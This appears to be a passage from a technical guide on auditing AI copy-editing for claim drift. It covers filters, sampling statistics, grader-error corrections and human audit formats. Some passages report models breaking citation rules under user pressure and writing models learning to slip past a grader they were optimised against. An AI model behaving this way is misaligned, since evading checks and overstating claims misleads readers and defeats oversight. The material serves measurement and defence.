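Yang and Wang tried rewriting whole papers before settling on single paragraphs. None of the 28 whole-paper rewrites passed. The failures included changed hedges, altered claims of novelty, and planned work described as completed.

Simple arithmetic could explain much of this. If every paragraph had a 70.5% chance of passing, independently of the others, a rewrite of 20 paragraphs would pass about once in a thousand attempts. The model may make errors at the same rate per paragraph whether it rewrites one or twenty, but separate checks let the operator keep the sound paragraphs and restore the original text of the rest. Yang and Wang did this when they had the model polish a whole paper in one pass. They kept the 74.8% of changed paragraphs that passed and restored the others. Rejecting a sound edit does little harm, since the original sentence is still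 there.

Checking each edit separately can miss problems that arise when edits are combined. When Yang and Wang put up to eight approved edits into one paper and had the checker judge the whole document, 3–5% of the combinations failed. Suppose an article says twice that a trial result comes from the drug's maker. One edit removes the first mention because the second remains, and another removes the second because the first remains. Either edit alone is harmless, but together they remove the attribution. The finished document therefore needs its own check.

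### Tighter rules for the editing model

Rules in the editor's prompt take less compute than extra graders. Jha and colleagues tested what they call "evidence-locked" rules, which restrict the editing model to the evidence it is given. They gave models a suitably hedged paragraph and the data behind it, and asked them to make the paragraph "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". A program counted a revision as drifted if it added a number that wasn't in the data, added a promotional or comparative term such as "dramatically", or contained fewer hedges than the original.

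| Model and rules | Promotional terms added | Hedges removed | Revisions that drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, ordinary prompt | 54 | 96 | 30 of 30 |
| gpt-4o-mini, evidence-locked | 0 | 29 | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| gpt-5.2, ordinary prompt | 2 | 55 | 15 of 15 |
| gpt-5.2, evidence-locked | 0 | 11 | 9 of 15 (60%) |

The rules eliminated promotional language but cut the share of drifted revisions by only about 40%, because both models kept removing hedges. This fits Belem and colleagues' earlier finding that an instruction to preserve certainty reduced changes in certainty but did not stop them.

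Jha and colleagues call the result preliminary. They used three synthetic paragraphs, two models from one company and a shortened version of their rules. The 45 evidence-locked revisions are far from independent because they come from so few paragraphs. The request to be "compelling" also encouraged overstatement, so ordinary copy-editing might cause less drift.

Counting hedging words is also an imperfect measure. The count falls when a revision cuts "may possibly" to "may", though the meaning hardly changes. Nor does the count detect a changed claim when a revision moves "may" from the main finding to a minor remark.

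A rule in a prompt also works only if the model keeps obeying it. In a related test, models had to cite only the supplied papers and leave a placeholder where those papers offered no support. When the user insisted that the editor wouldn't accept placeholders, gpt-4o-mini broke the rule for 72% of the unsupported topics and gpt-5.2 for 8%. Repeated rejections in a revision loop might also lead a model to break its rules, though the study didn't test this.

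### Does every rule become a new target?

One objection to all these remedies is that optimisation will get around each new rule. Pham and colleagues' results support this, because their penalty for copying led a model to decline most questions. Fixed rules also leave obvious gaps. Yang and Wang's program compares which numbers occur in each version, so it would pass the earlier edit that moved "2019" from the trial to the report.

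A new rule still narrows which edits can pass if it is a veto, meaning that any edit that breaks it fails, whatever its other merits. Adding a veto to a filter can't let through an edit that the filter would have rejected before. A penalty, such as the copying penalty, offers no such guarantee, because a text can make up for it with a higher score elsewhere.

In the earlier blind-spot example, best-of-16 chose a drifted edit 28% of the time. A veto that removes 90% of the drifted candidates before ranking lowers this to about 3%. Generating more candidates could undo the benefit, but it would take about 350, compared with 35 without the veto, before the chosen edit was more likely than not to be drifted.

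A veto can still raise the escape rate. In the filtering example, a new rule that rejected 30% of the sound edits and none of the altered ones would raise the rate from 2.3% to 3.2%, because the same 20 altered edits would be published among fewer sound ones. A rule against changing any number could do this if most of the remaining errors were lost hedges. The operator needs to know which errors still get through before choosing the next rule, and graders that all miss the same errors can't identify them.

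## Which edits should be sampled for human checking, and how many?

Automated graders can all miss the same errors, so people need to compare edits with their sources to find them. People can check only a small fraction of the edits, and they should sample from those the grader passed, because readers will see those edits and checking the rejected ones reveals nothing about the ones that passed.

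Auditing only rejected edits doesn't show how many altered claims were published. In the earlier filtering example, an operator might audit the 125 rejected edits because someone may have to look at them anyway. The operator would find that 80 altered a claim and 45 were sound, which is useful for measuring false alarms. But the result would be the same whether the 875 published edits contained 20 altered claims or 200.

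Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove a general version of this point for searches that select some items from a collection for people to review and exclude the rest. Labels from the reviewed items can't establish any useful limit on how many relevant items the search excluded, even with unlimited unlabelled data. The same applies to an edit filter, where the edits that pass are the excluded items and the edits that alter claims are the relevant ones.

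### The elusion test in legal review

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for decades. In American lawsuits, each side must give the other the documents relevant to the case, and may have to search millions of emails to find them. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1985 study in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%.

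An elusion test checks for such misses. Reviewers draw a random sample from the documents they plan to discard, and the share that is relevant is the elusion rate. Multiplying this rate by the number of discarded documents estimates how many relevant documents the search missed. The escape rate of an edit filter is the same measure, with altered claims in place of relevant documents.

A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss much of what it was looking for. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of a million documents, 100,000 of them relevant. A search returns 55,000 of the relevant documents and leaves the other 45,000 among 900,000 discarded ones. The elusion rate is only 5%, but the search missed 45% of the relevant documents. Similarly, the filter in the editing example has an escape rate of 2.3%, although the grader missed 20% of the altered claims. The escape rate matters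 to readers of the published text, while the 20% matters to anyone deciding whether to replace the grader.

In a 2023 patent case, *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, Deal Genius ran such a test on the roughly 590,000 documents it had set aside. It sampled 2,397 of them and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle the dispute, applied this rate to the set-aside pile, which had since grown to 662,502 documents, and estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. But another search term proposed by O2COOL returned 28 documents, all of them relevant. Favro noted that the sample had contained none of the 28, concluded that the low rate might be "misleading", and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search.

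The order was reasonable, but the 28 documents are weak evidence that the sample was faulty. A sample of one document in every 246 has an 89% chance of missing all of any particular 28, and the test had already implied that hundreds were left. Random sampling is a good way to estimate how many errors remain, but someone who knows what to look for can find more of them with a targeted search.

The estimate of 530 was also very uncertain, because two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.01% to 0.30%, or about 70 to 2,000 documents in the whole pile. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), lawyers developed an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399, which give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence when the rate is near 50%. When the rate is below 1%, a two-point margin is useless as a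 target, because 2% of 662,502 documents is more than 13,000. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that describing samples by their margin of error makes estimates look more precise than they are.

### How many edits to check

Suppose a share $p$ of the passed edits alter a claim, and auditors check $n$ of them at random. The chance that all $n$ are sound is $(1-p)^n$. If this chance is 5% or less and the auditors find no altered claims, the operator can rule out an escape rate of $p$ or higher with 95% confidence. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the required sample:

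$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Escape rate to rule out | Edits to check, all of which must be sound |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Since $\ln(0.05)$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small, the formula is close to $3/p$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a sample of 300 edits contains no errors, the escape rate is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

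The formula doesn't include the number of passed edits, so a random sample of 300 is as informative about 5 million edits as about 50,000. The operator needs fewer only when the sample is a sizeable share of the total. But if 1% of 5 million edits alter a claim, that makes 50,000 altered claims, so a large publisher may want a stricter limit.

A single altered claim in the sample weakens the result considerably. If auditors find one in 300 edits, the operator can rule out only rates above about 1.6%. That limit rises to about 2.1% with two and 2.6% with three. To rule out rates above 1% despite finding one altered claim, the auditors would have to check 473 edits.

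An operator who plans on a clean sample should also consider how likely one is. If the true escape rate is 0.5%, half the limit, a sample of 300 will be clean only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it will be clean 74% of the time. The smallest sample that could show the escape rate is below the limit is therefore often too small in practice, unless the true rate is far below it.

Measuring a low rate precisely takes even more work. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, reviewers check 1,500 discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones. The estimated rate is 0.67%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.35% to 1.2%.

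Auditors can't avoid these sample sizes by choosing edits cleverly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that ruling out $m$ missed items among $N_0$ excluded ones takes on the order of $N_0/m$ labels, even if the auditors choose each item in light of earlier results and also check every item that was not excluded. With 50,000 passed edits, it takes about 300 clean checks to rule out 500 altered claims, 2,900 to rule out 50, and 22,500 to rule out 5. These calculations all assume that auditors notice every altered claim in the sample, but in practice they miss some.

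### Checking risky edits more often

The limit on labels applies to guarantees that hold no matter which edits contain altered claims. An operator who wants a good estimate can often do better with stratified sampling, which uses existing knowledge about which edits are likely to contain them. The operator divides the edits into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each.

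Suppose a filter has passed 50,000 edits. A program compares each edit with its source and finds that 10,000 of them change a hedge, a number, the scope of a claim or an attribution. In this invented example, 4% of these high-risk edits (400) alter a claim, compared with 0.2% of the other 40,000 (80), for an overall escape rate of 0.96%. The operator doesn't know these rates and can check only 500 edits.

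| How the 500 checks are divided | Altered claims found, on average | Standard error of the estimated escape rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 50,000 | 4.8 | 0.44 points |
| 250 high-risk, 250 other | 10.5 | 0.34 points |
| 400 high-risk, 100 other | 16.2 | 0.41 points |

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. Of the splits compared, the even split has the smallest standard error, and the 400/100 split finds the most altered claims. The best division for estimating the rate is about 262 to 238, so the even split is close to ideal. For finding errors, it is best to spend all 500 checks on high-risk edits, which would uncover about 20 altered claims but give no information about the other 40,000 edits.

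To estimate the escape rate from a stratified sample, the operator must weight each group by its share of all the passed edits:

$$\hat{p} = 0.2\,\hat{p}_{\text{high}} + 0.8\,\hat{p}_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose that, with the even split, checkers find 10 altered claims among the high-risk edits and 1 among the others. The rates are 4% and 0.4%, so the overall estimate is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.4%, or 1.12%. Dividing 11 by 500 gives 2.2%, about twice as much, because high-risk edits make up a much larger share of the sample than of the published text.

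The weights are also why the 400/100 split estimates the rate less well. Each of the 100 other edits represents 400 published ones. If 16 of the high-risk edits are altered and none of the other 100 are, the estimate is 0.8%. If one of the 100 is also altered, which happens in nearly one sample in five, the estimate doubles to 1.6%.

The standard error is a poor guide when a group's sample contains no errors. With the even split, all 250 sampled low-risk edits will be sound about 61% of the time, and the usual formula then treats the group's error rate as exactly zero. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 250 edits rules out only rates above 1.2%. The group's 40,000 edits could still include 480 altered claims, which is the actual total for the whole batch.

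Ahmadia and colleagues recommend simple random sampling for most legal reviews, because stratifying adds complexity. They would stratify only when the groups are likely to differ. Groups of edits probably do, since changing a hedge carries a very different risk from changing a comma. However, a program that sorts edits by risk can easily detect a changed number or a missing "may", but not a reordering of sentences that implies a new cause. Sampling the low-risk group is the only protection against errors that nobody thought to look for.

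Auditors can also search for suspicious edits, such as those that add the verb "reduces". They should correct whatever they find but leave it out of the estimate, because the estimate is valid only for edits chosen at random.

### Combining human and automated verdicts

Human checks are expensive, while a grader can check every edit. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that uses a grader's verdicts on every edit to make an estimate from a small human-checked sample more precise. The method uses the human labels to measure and correct for the grader's average error, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the grader is biased.

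The verdicts of the grader that did the filtering are no help here, because it gave every edit in the pile the same verdict, a pass. The operator needs either its numerical scores or a held-out grader that flags some of the passed edits. The estimate of the escape rate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \;+\; \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right)$$

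The first term is the share of the $n$ human-checked edits that alter a claim, with $Y_i$ equal to 1 for an altered claim and 0 otherwise. The bracket compares the share of all $N$ edits that the held-out grader flags ($f = 1$) with the share it flags in the human-checked sample. If the flagged share is higher in the sample, the share of altered claims probably is too, so the formula lowers the estimate. The weight $\lambda$, which is 1 in the original method, sets the size of this correction.

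Suppose people check a random 500 of the 50,000 edits and find 7 altered claims, or 1.4%. The held-out grader flags 12 of these 500, or 2.4%, but 1.7% of the whole batch. With $\lambda$ at 1, the estimate subtracts the full 0.7-point difference between the grader's two rates from 1.4%, giving 0.7%. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, it subtracts 0.28 points, giving 1.12%, which is closer to the true rate of 0.96%.

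*PPI++* (2023) introduced the adjustable weight because the original method can give wider intervals than the human labels alone when the predictions are inaccurate. This can easily happen when errors are rare. Suppose the held-out grader catches 70% of the altered claims and wrongly flags 1% of the sound edits. Sound edits are so common that most of its flags are still false alarms. With $\lambda$ at 1, the interval would be about 16% wider than one based on the human checks alone. The best weight is about 0.4, which makes the estimate from 500 human checks about as precise as one from 690 checks without the grader.

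Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, find that when the grader has checked far more texts than people have, the share of human labels it saves is roughly the square of its correlation with the human scores. Their experiments compared machine translation systems, but the same algebra applies to an escape rate. The grader in the example saves 28% of the labels. A grader that caught 40% of the altered claims and wrongly flagged 2% of the sound edits would save only 6%, which may not justify the extra work.

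The method can also divide edits into groups, or strata, and correct for the grader's errors separately in each. A grader may be good at catching wrong numbers and bad at catching lost hedges, so a single correction for all edits fits neither group well. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes a version that weights each group's correction by the group's share of the data. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch and Maynez, 2024) shows that stratifying can tighten the intervals substantially when the grader's accuracy varies between groups, if the operator chooses the groups and sample sizes well.

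### Correcting the grader's own count

Some operators try to avoid a new human sample by using what they already know about the grader. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of altered edits that it flags, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of sound edits that it passes. The flagged edits consist of the altered ones it catches and the sound ones it flags by mistake. If $\theta$ is the true share of altered edits, the share it flags is

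$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for $\theta$:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a grader flags 5% of a new batch of edits, and that in an earlier test on ordinary edits its sensitivity was 80% and its specificity 98%. Correcting for these error rates gives 0.03/0.78, so about 3.8% of the edits alter a claim. But the operator has since trained the writing model against this grader, and the model has learned to avoid the changes the grader catches. If the grader's sensitivity on the optimised text is only 40% and its specificity is still 98%, the corrected figure is 0.03/0.38, or 7.9%.

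The effect on the published text is even larger. After the operator removes the flagged edits, the escape rate is 5.0%, whereas the earlier test implied 0.8%. The grader flags 5% of edits in either case, so the operator can't detect the difference from its verdicts alone.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction partly because it still works when the share of faulty texts differs between the labelled data and the new batch, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This helps an operator who collects human labels once and then evaluates many batches. But optimising text against the grader changes its sensitivity, so the correction is unreliable for optimised text, where the operator most needs it.

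A judge's error rates can differ between writing models even when nobody has optimised against it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But when Fiedler applied the same judge error rates to both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, and the upper end of the 95% interval still put it 19 points behind. The judge, Mistral Large, was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers but considerably better on Qwen's.

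The error was so large because the formula divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The smaller this number is, the more it magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. When altered claims are rare, the estimate is especially sensitive to the assumed specificity. In the editing example, lowering the assumed specificity from 98% to 97% cuts the estimate from 3.8% to 2.6%.

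The correction may not save any human work either. Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. For every judge, using the human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to help. In one of their calculations, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity needs about 200 human labels to give an interval just under 10 percentage points wide. That is far too wide for estimating an escape rate near 1%.

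An operator who still wants to use the correction should measure the grader's error rates again on edits from the current model. If those edits are a random sample, their human labels give a direct estimate of the share that alter a claim, and prediction-powered inference can make that estimate more precise without assuming that the old error rates still hold. Fiedler advises anyone who publishes such figures to state whether they are corrected, which texts the human labels came from, and how accurate the grader was, and to give a confidence interval for each estimate.

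### Several edits from the same article

The sample-size formulas assume that edits are independent, but edits to the same article often are not. If the writing model misreads a trial as proof that a drug works, it may drop the hedge from every sentence about that trial, and ten altered claims in the article would then be closer to one mistake than to ten independent ones.

Survey statisticians measure the effect with the formula

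$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of edits checked per article and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two edits in the same article. Suppose auditors check 10 edits in each of 50 articles and $\rho$ is 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so the 500 checks are worth only about 180 independent ones. The standard error of the simple random sample would rise from 0.44 to 0.73 points. A clean sample would rule out rates above roughly 1.7%, not the 0.6% that the rule of three gives for 500.

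Checking ten edits in one article takes less time than checking one edit in each of ten articles, because the auditor reads the source only once. Whether the time saved is worthwhile depends on how strongly errors in the same article are correlated, which a pilot can estimate. If there is no time for a pilot, it is safer to sample one edit per article, with each article's chance of selection proportional to its number of edits.

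If the sample contains several edits per article, the operator can calculate the interval with a bootstrap that resamples whole articles instead of single edits. The computer draws many new samples from the original one, allowing repeats, and records how much the estimate varies. Each draw has to follow the structure of the original sample, or the interval will be too narrow. Fiedler also uses the bootstrap to compare models.

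### A new sample for each round

An audit applies only to the system that produced the edits. If the operator changes the writing model, the prompt, the grader, the threshold or the number of candidates per passage, the escape rate can change. In the earlier best-of-n example, a good result with 2 candidates per passage was badly misleading about the escape rate with 16.

Audit labels are useful for training because they show what the grader misses, but once the operator has used them to improve the system, the operator can no longer use them to measure it. Suppose an audit of 500 edits finds 10 altered claims, and the operator adds all 10 to the grader's training examples. The new grader will probably reject those 10, so a second check of the same 500 edits will make the problem appear fixed, even though similar errors elsewhere in the batch may still pass.

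Labels can also leak without any training. An engineer who reads the audit results and adds "never change 'associated with' to 'reduces'" to the prompt has used those results for optimisation. An operator does the same by trying five thresholds on one sample and reporting the escape rate of the best one. The best threshold probably benefited from luck, which is another case of the optimiser's curse.

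Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore separate the labels used to design a system from those used to certify it. The operator may use the design labels freely, but must fix the system and the rule for passing the audit before anyone looks at the certification labels. Their method can certify several thresholds together if the operator fixes the list in advance. The operator could draw two random samples in each round, give one to the engineers and withhold the other until the system is final. After the audit, the operator can add the second sample to the training data, but needs a new one for the next round.

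Even fresh samples can mislead an operator who keeps drawing them until one is clean, meaning it contains no altered claims. If the true escape rate is 1%, a sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of being clean. An operator who draws up to ten such samples without lowering that rate has a 39% chance of getting at least one clean result. The audit report should therefore include every sample, not only the last.

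### Comparing with the original source

When a text goes through several rounds of editing, auditors should compare the latest version with the original source, not with the previous version. Otherwise they can find a low error rate in every round while the text drifts further from the source.

Suppose each pass alters a claim in 1% of passages, and later passes never restore the original meaning. After $k$ passes, the share of passages with an altered claim is

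$$1 - (1-0.01)^k$$

If each pass alters 1% of the claims, about 5% will have been altered after 5 passes and 18% after 20. An auditor who compares each version only with the previous one would report 1% every time. In DELEGATE-52's tests of repeated editing, damage also accumulated over 20 edits, though less evenly.

An auditor who compares only neighbouring versions can also miss a change that happens in small steps. In the running example, the claim about the drug might go from "was associated with fewer relapses" to "was linked to a drop in relapses", then to "brought a drop in relapses", and finally to "reduced relapses". The auditor could accept each step as a fair rewording of the one before. The change from association to cause becomes obvious only when the auditor compares the last version with the first.

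The sample has to cover old errors too. If a passage lost its hedge in the third round and hasn't changed since, a sample of the twentieth round's edits can't include it. To estimate how much of the published text is wrong, the operator should sample from all of the current text, including passages the latest round didn't change, and keep a copy of every original source to compare them with.

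## How should people check an edit, and how much do they miss?

Human auditors find only some of the altered claims in a sample. The share they notice, called the catch rate, depends on their skill, the rules for what counts as a change, and what they see while deciding. An operator therefore has to choose an audit format and then estimate how many altered claims the auditors missed.

### What the auditor sees

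| Format | Drift it exposes | Drift it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the edit alone | Nonsense and self-contradiction | Almost everything else, including omissions |
| Reading the source with the changes marked | Deleted hedges, dates and speakers, and altered numbers | Changes of meaning that come from reordering or from several small edits together |
| Listing the source's claims, then looking for each one in the edit | Omissions, lost attribution, wider scope | Claims that the edit adds |
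| Marking the faulty words in the edit | Added or strengthened wording | Omissions, which leave no words to mark |
| Answering questions from the edited text | Omissions and changes in whatever the questions cover | Everything else |

People can find claim drift only by comparing an edit with its source. The sentence "The drug reduces relapses in adults" reads well on its own, so a reader without the source would not see what is wrong with it.

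Marked changes suit light copy-editing, because an auditor who sees "its maker reported" struck out can object. But each mark looks like a small matter of style, so an auditor can approve five in a row without noticing that together they turn one company's report into a general fact. After a heavy rewrite, nearly every word is marked, and the marks are no longer useful.

An auditor can do the claim-by-claim check by hand, listing the source's claims and then looking for each one in the edit. This takes longer but is the best protection against omission. The auditor writes the list before opening the edit, so the edit's smooth wording can't influence it. To catch additions, the auditor must also check the edit's claims against the source.

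In error-span annotation, auditors mark the faulty words and label the type of error, which helps people later settle disagreements or fix the model. To cover omissions, auditors also need to be able to mark words in the source that have no counterpart in the edit.

### Comprehension questions

Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, used the question format to test nine systems that rewrite text in simpler language. The test used 60 news passages with three multiple-choice questions each. Each passage had 11 versions: the original, a simplification by a human editor, and one from each system. The 112 readers, all native English speakers, each answered questions on six passages. Every question had one correct answer, three wrong ones, and an option for readers who thought the passage didn't support an answer. One of the wrong answers was a plausible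 misreading of the relevant sentence.

| Version | Correct | Plausible misreading | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3% | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| Human simplification | 77.2% | 5.6% | 14.4% |
| MUSS (best system) | 76.1% | 6.7% | 13.9% |
| ChatGPT | 74.4% | 9.4% | 15.0% |
| Keep It Simple (worst system) | 20.5% | 7.2% | 64.5% |

The test can detect omissions because readers can mark a question "unanswerable". Keep It Simple cut the passages from an average of 137 words to 74, and readers could no longer answer most of the questions. The result is less clear for the better systems, and the "unanswerable" figures are not evidence that the best one, MUSS, lost anything. Readers marked at least 14% of its questions unanswerable, from which Agrawal and Carpuat conclude that even MUSS fails to preserve meaning, but readers also marked 12% of the questions about the original and 14% of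 those about the human simplification. With 180 answers per version, each percentage of correct answers also has a standard error of about three points, so gaps of two or four points could easily be chance.

The questions also cover only part of each passage. In one of the paper's examples, a robotics researcher says that an "off-the-shelf" drone will crash if it loses radio contact, and that his programme "proposes" using drones to inspect infrastructure. The simplified version says that any drone will crash if it loses contact, and that the programme "will" use drones for inspection. This broadens one claim and makes the other more certain, but a reader of either version would give the same answers to all three questions.

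To catch this kind of drift, the operator would have to write questions about hedges, scope and speakers, such as "Who reported the result?", before seeing the edit. That is a lot of work for one passage. The format is better suited to comparing editing systems than to counting altered claims.

### Small units and written rules

Auditors who give one verdict on a whole text tend to pass it despite a single error. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) took summaries that people had labelled faithful in four published benchmarks and had five language models judge each sentence separately. All five models flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of these summaries, depending on the benchmark. An annotator compared 78 of the flagged sentences with their sources and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful, with errors that included overstatements and wrong attributions. The true number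 of missed errors is probably higher, because this method finds only those that all five models flagged.

Smaller units also make auditors more consistent. In *LongEval* (2023), annotators agreed more when they judged short stretches of long summaries than when they rated the same summaries as a whole. Even a sentence can be too large a unit. Zhang and colleagues found unsupported claims inside sentences that people had labelled faithful, and the one-sentence drug edit contains five changes. Auditors should therefore judge each claim separately.

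Checkers also need rules for borderline cases. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) give the example of an article that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus won six green jackets and a summary that says he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would call the summary supported, but someone who doesn't know that the Masters winner gets a green jacket would not. Ding and colleagues put sentences that are supported only with outside knowledge in a separate category, which contained about 9% of the machine-written sentences. They use another category for sentences that are faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another.

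Their annotators had to pass a quiz on hard cases. They also answered a series of simpler questions on the way to each label, such as whether the document supported the sentence, and the software refused any label that contradicted those answers. *FEQA* (2020) used a similar decision tree after a pilot in which crowd workers often disagreed. Neither scheme has specific rules for hedges, so an operator would have to add them. For the drug sentence they might look like this:

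| Change | Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "was associated with" becomes "was linked to" | Same claim | Synonyms of equal strength are fine |
| "was associated with" becomes "reduced" | Altered | An association may not become a cause, even if the auditor knows it to be true |
| "was associated with" becomes "may have been associated with" | Altered | Adding doubt counts as much as removing it |
| "of 212 adults" disappears | Omission | Record lost details separately, unless the loss widens the claim |
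| "its maker reported" disappears | Altered | A reported claim keeps its speaker |

Another operator could reasonably decide some of these cases differently. For example, a publisher of one-line summaries might have to leave out who made a claim. But unless the auditors all follow the same rules, two audits may differ only because different people did them.

### How often annotators agree

Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

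$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal when errors are rare. Suppose Ana and Ben check the same 1,000 edits. Ana flags 20, Ben flags 15, and 10 edits are on both lists. They agree on 985 edits, or 98.5%, even though Ben flags only half of the edits that Ana flags. If they flagged edits at random at the same rates, they would agree on about 96.6%, so kappa is only 0.56.

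Published agreement between annotators is highest for short texts checked against an explicit standard. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), annotators who compared short answers with a reference answer reached a kappa of 0.81. *HalluVerse25* (2025) reports agreement of 0.72 to 0.81, depending on the language, for annotators who saw original and edited sentences side by side. Those edits were meant to contain errors, which presumably made the errors easier to find than in an ordinary batch.

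Agreement is lower for longer or harder material. In *FABLES* (2024), two readers who checked single claims from summaries of whole books agreed 91.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.46 for answers that the researchers had selected as likely to be wrong. When Agrawal and Carpuat had a second group of readers answer some of their questions, kappa was 0.44. The lowest of these figures, and the most relevant to hedges, is about 0.25, from annotators in the study by Belem and colleagues who rated how certain a text sounded.

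Some of this disagreement is about ambiguous texts, which auditors can often recognise. In *VeriTrail* (2025), agreement dropped to 0.38 on a similar scale for claims where at least one annotator had reported being unsure. An "unsure" box on the audit form is an easy way to find the cases that need discussion.

### Auditors who agree and still miss errors

Auditors can agree closely and still miss errors, because they can overlook the same ones. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had people check 96 machine-written summaries of amateur short stories in three ways. After pooling the results, they found a real error in 60 summaries, and the other 36 seemed sound.

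| Who checked, and how | Kappa | Faulty summaries caught | Sound summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three freelancers, sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 of 60 (58%) | 0 of 36 |
| Three of the researchers, whole summaries, then discussion | 0.27 | 43 of 60 (72%) | 0 of 36 |
| Three other freelancers, whole summaries, with error suggestions from GPT-4 | 0.23 | 50 of 60 (83%) | 15 of 36 |

The group with nearly perfect agreement caught the fewest errors. The researchers initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries, but discussion raised their catch rate well above the freelancers'. The researchers still missed more than a quarter of the faulty summaries. Only the third group caught one misattribution, in which the summary says a man turns a woman down and insults her. In the story, it is his husband who insults her.

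These catch rates are probably too high, because the 60 faulty summaries include only those that somebody found. The zeros in the last column also mean little, since the researchers counted every error the first two groups reported as real. Stories leave more to interpretation than encyclopedia articles do, so people may do better on factual prose.

The choice of auditors also made a large difference. In an earlier trial, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, rated 97% of the summaries faithful. Freelancers hired through Upwork rated 64% faithful, and the pooled results gave 37.5%.

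### Keeping judgements independent

Auditors should record a verdict before they see the grader's result. GPT-4's suggestions helped the third group find more errors, but also led them to believe that 15 sound summaries were faulty. An operator can get most of the benefit by showing auditors such suggestions only after they have judged the edit unaided, and by separately recording any additional errors they then find.

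If auditors know that every edit in the sample passed the grader, they know the verdict on each one and may check less carefully. Mixing in some rejected edits, which are left out of the estimate, keeps auditors from knowing whether a given edit passed.

Auditors can also work without knowing which text is the edit. The software labels the two texts A and B in random order, and the auditor lists every difference in what they claim and says which version claims more. This prevents auditors from marking the edit down because they distrust machine writing, or excusing it because they assume that an edit is an improvement. The software should highlight the differences in both texts, because struck-out words would show which one is the original.

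At least two people should read each edit. In the translation experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, a lone rater penalised one wording and accepted a nearly identical one. How the verdicts are combined also matters. Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle change. Three auditors deciding by majority would catch it 22% of the time, less often than one auditor alone, but they would catch it 66% of the time if a flag from any of them were enough. Subbiah and colleagues counted an error in the sentence-by-sentence check only if at least two freelancers flagged the same sentence, which may explain some of the misses.

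Accepting every flag also means accepting every false alarm, so someone has to adjudicate. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) had two people check each summary and a third consider both verdicts when the two disagreed. When errors are rare, the adjudicator should also check the flags that the auditors agree on, because there are few of them and each one has a large effect on the estimated escape rate.

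When an audit compares several editing systems, one person could check every system's version of a passage. This removes differences in strictness between auditors and saves reading time. In *FABLES*, one annotator checked all five summaries of each book. But by the second version, the auditor knows the source and remembers what went wrong in the first. For this reason, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) let each person see a question only once. Auditors can solve the problems of both strictness and memory by rotating, so that each checks work from every system but never two versions of the same passage.

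### Planting errors

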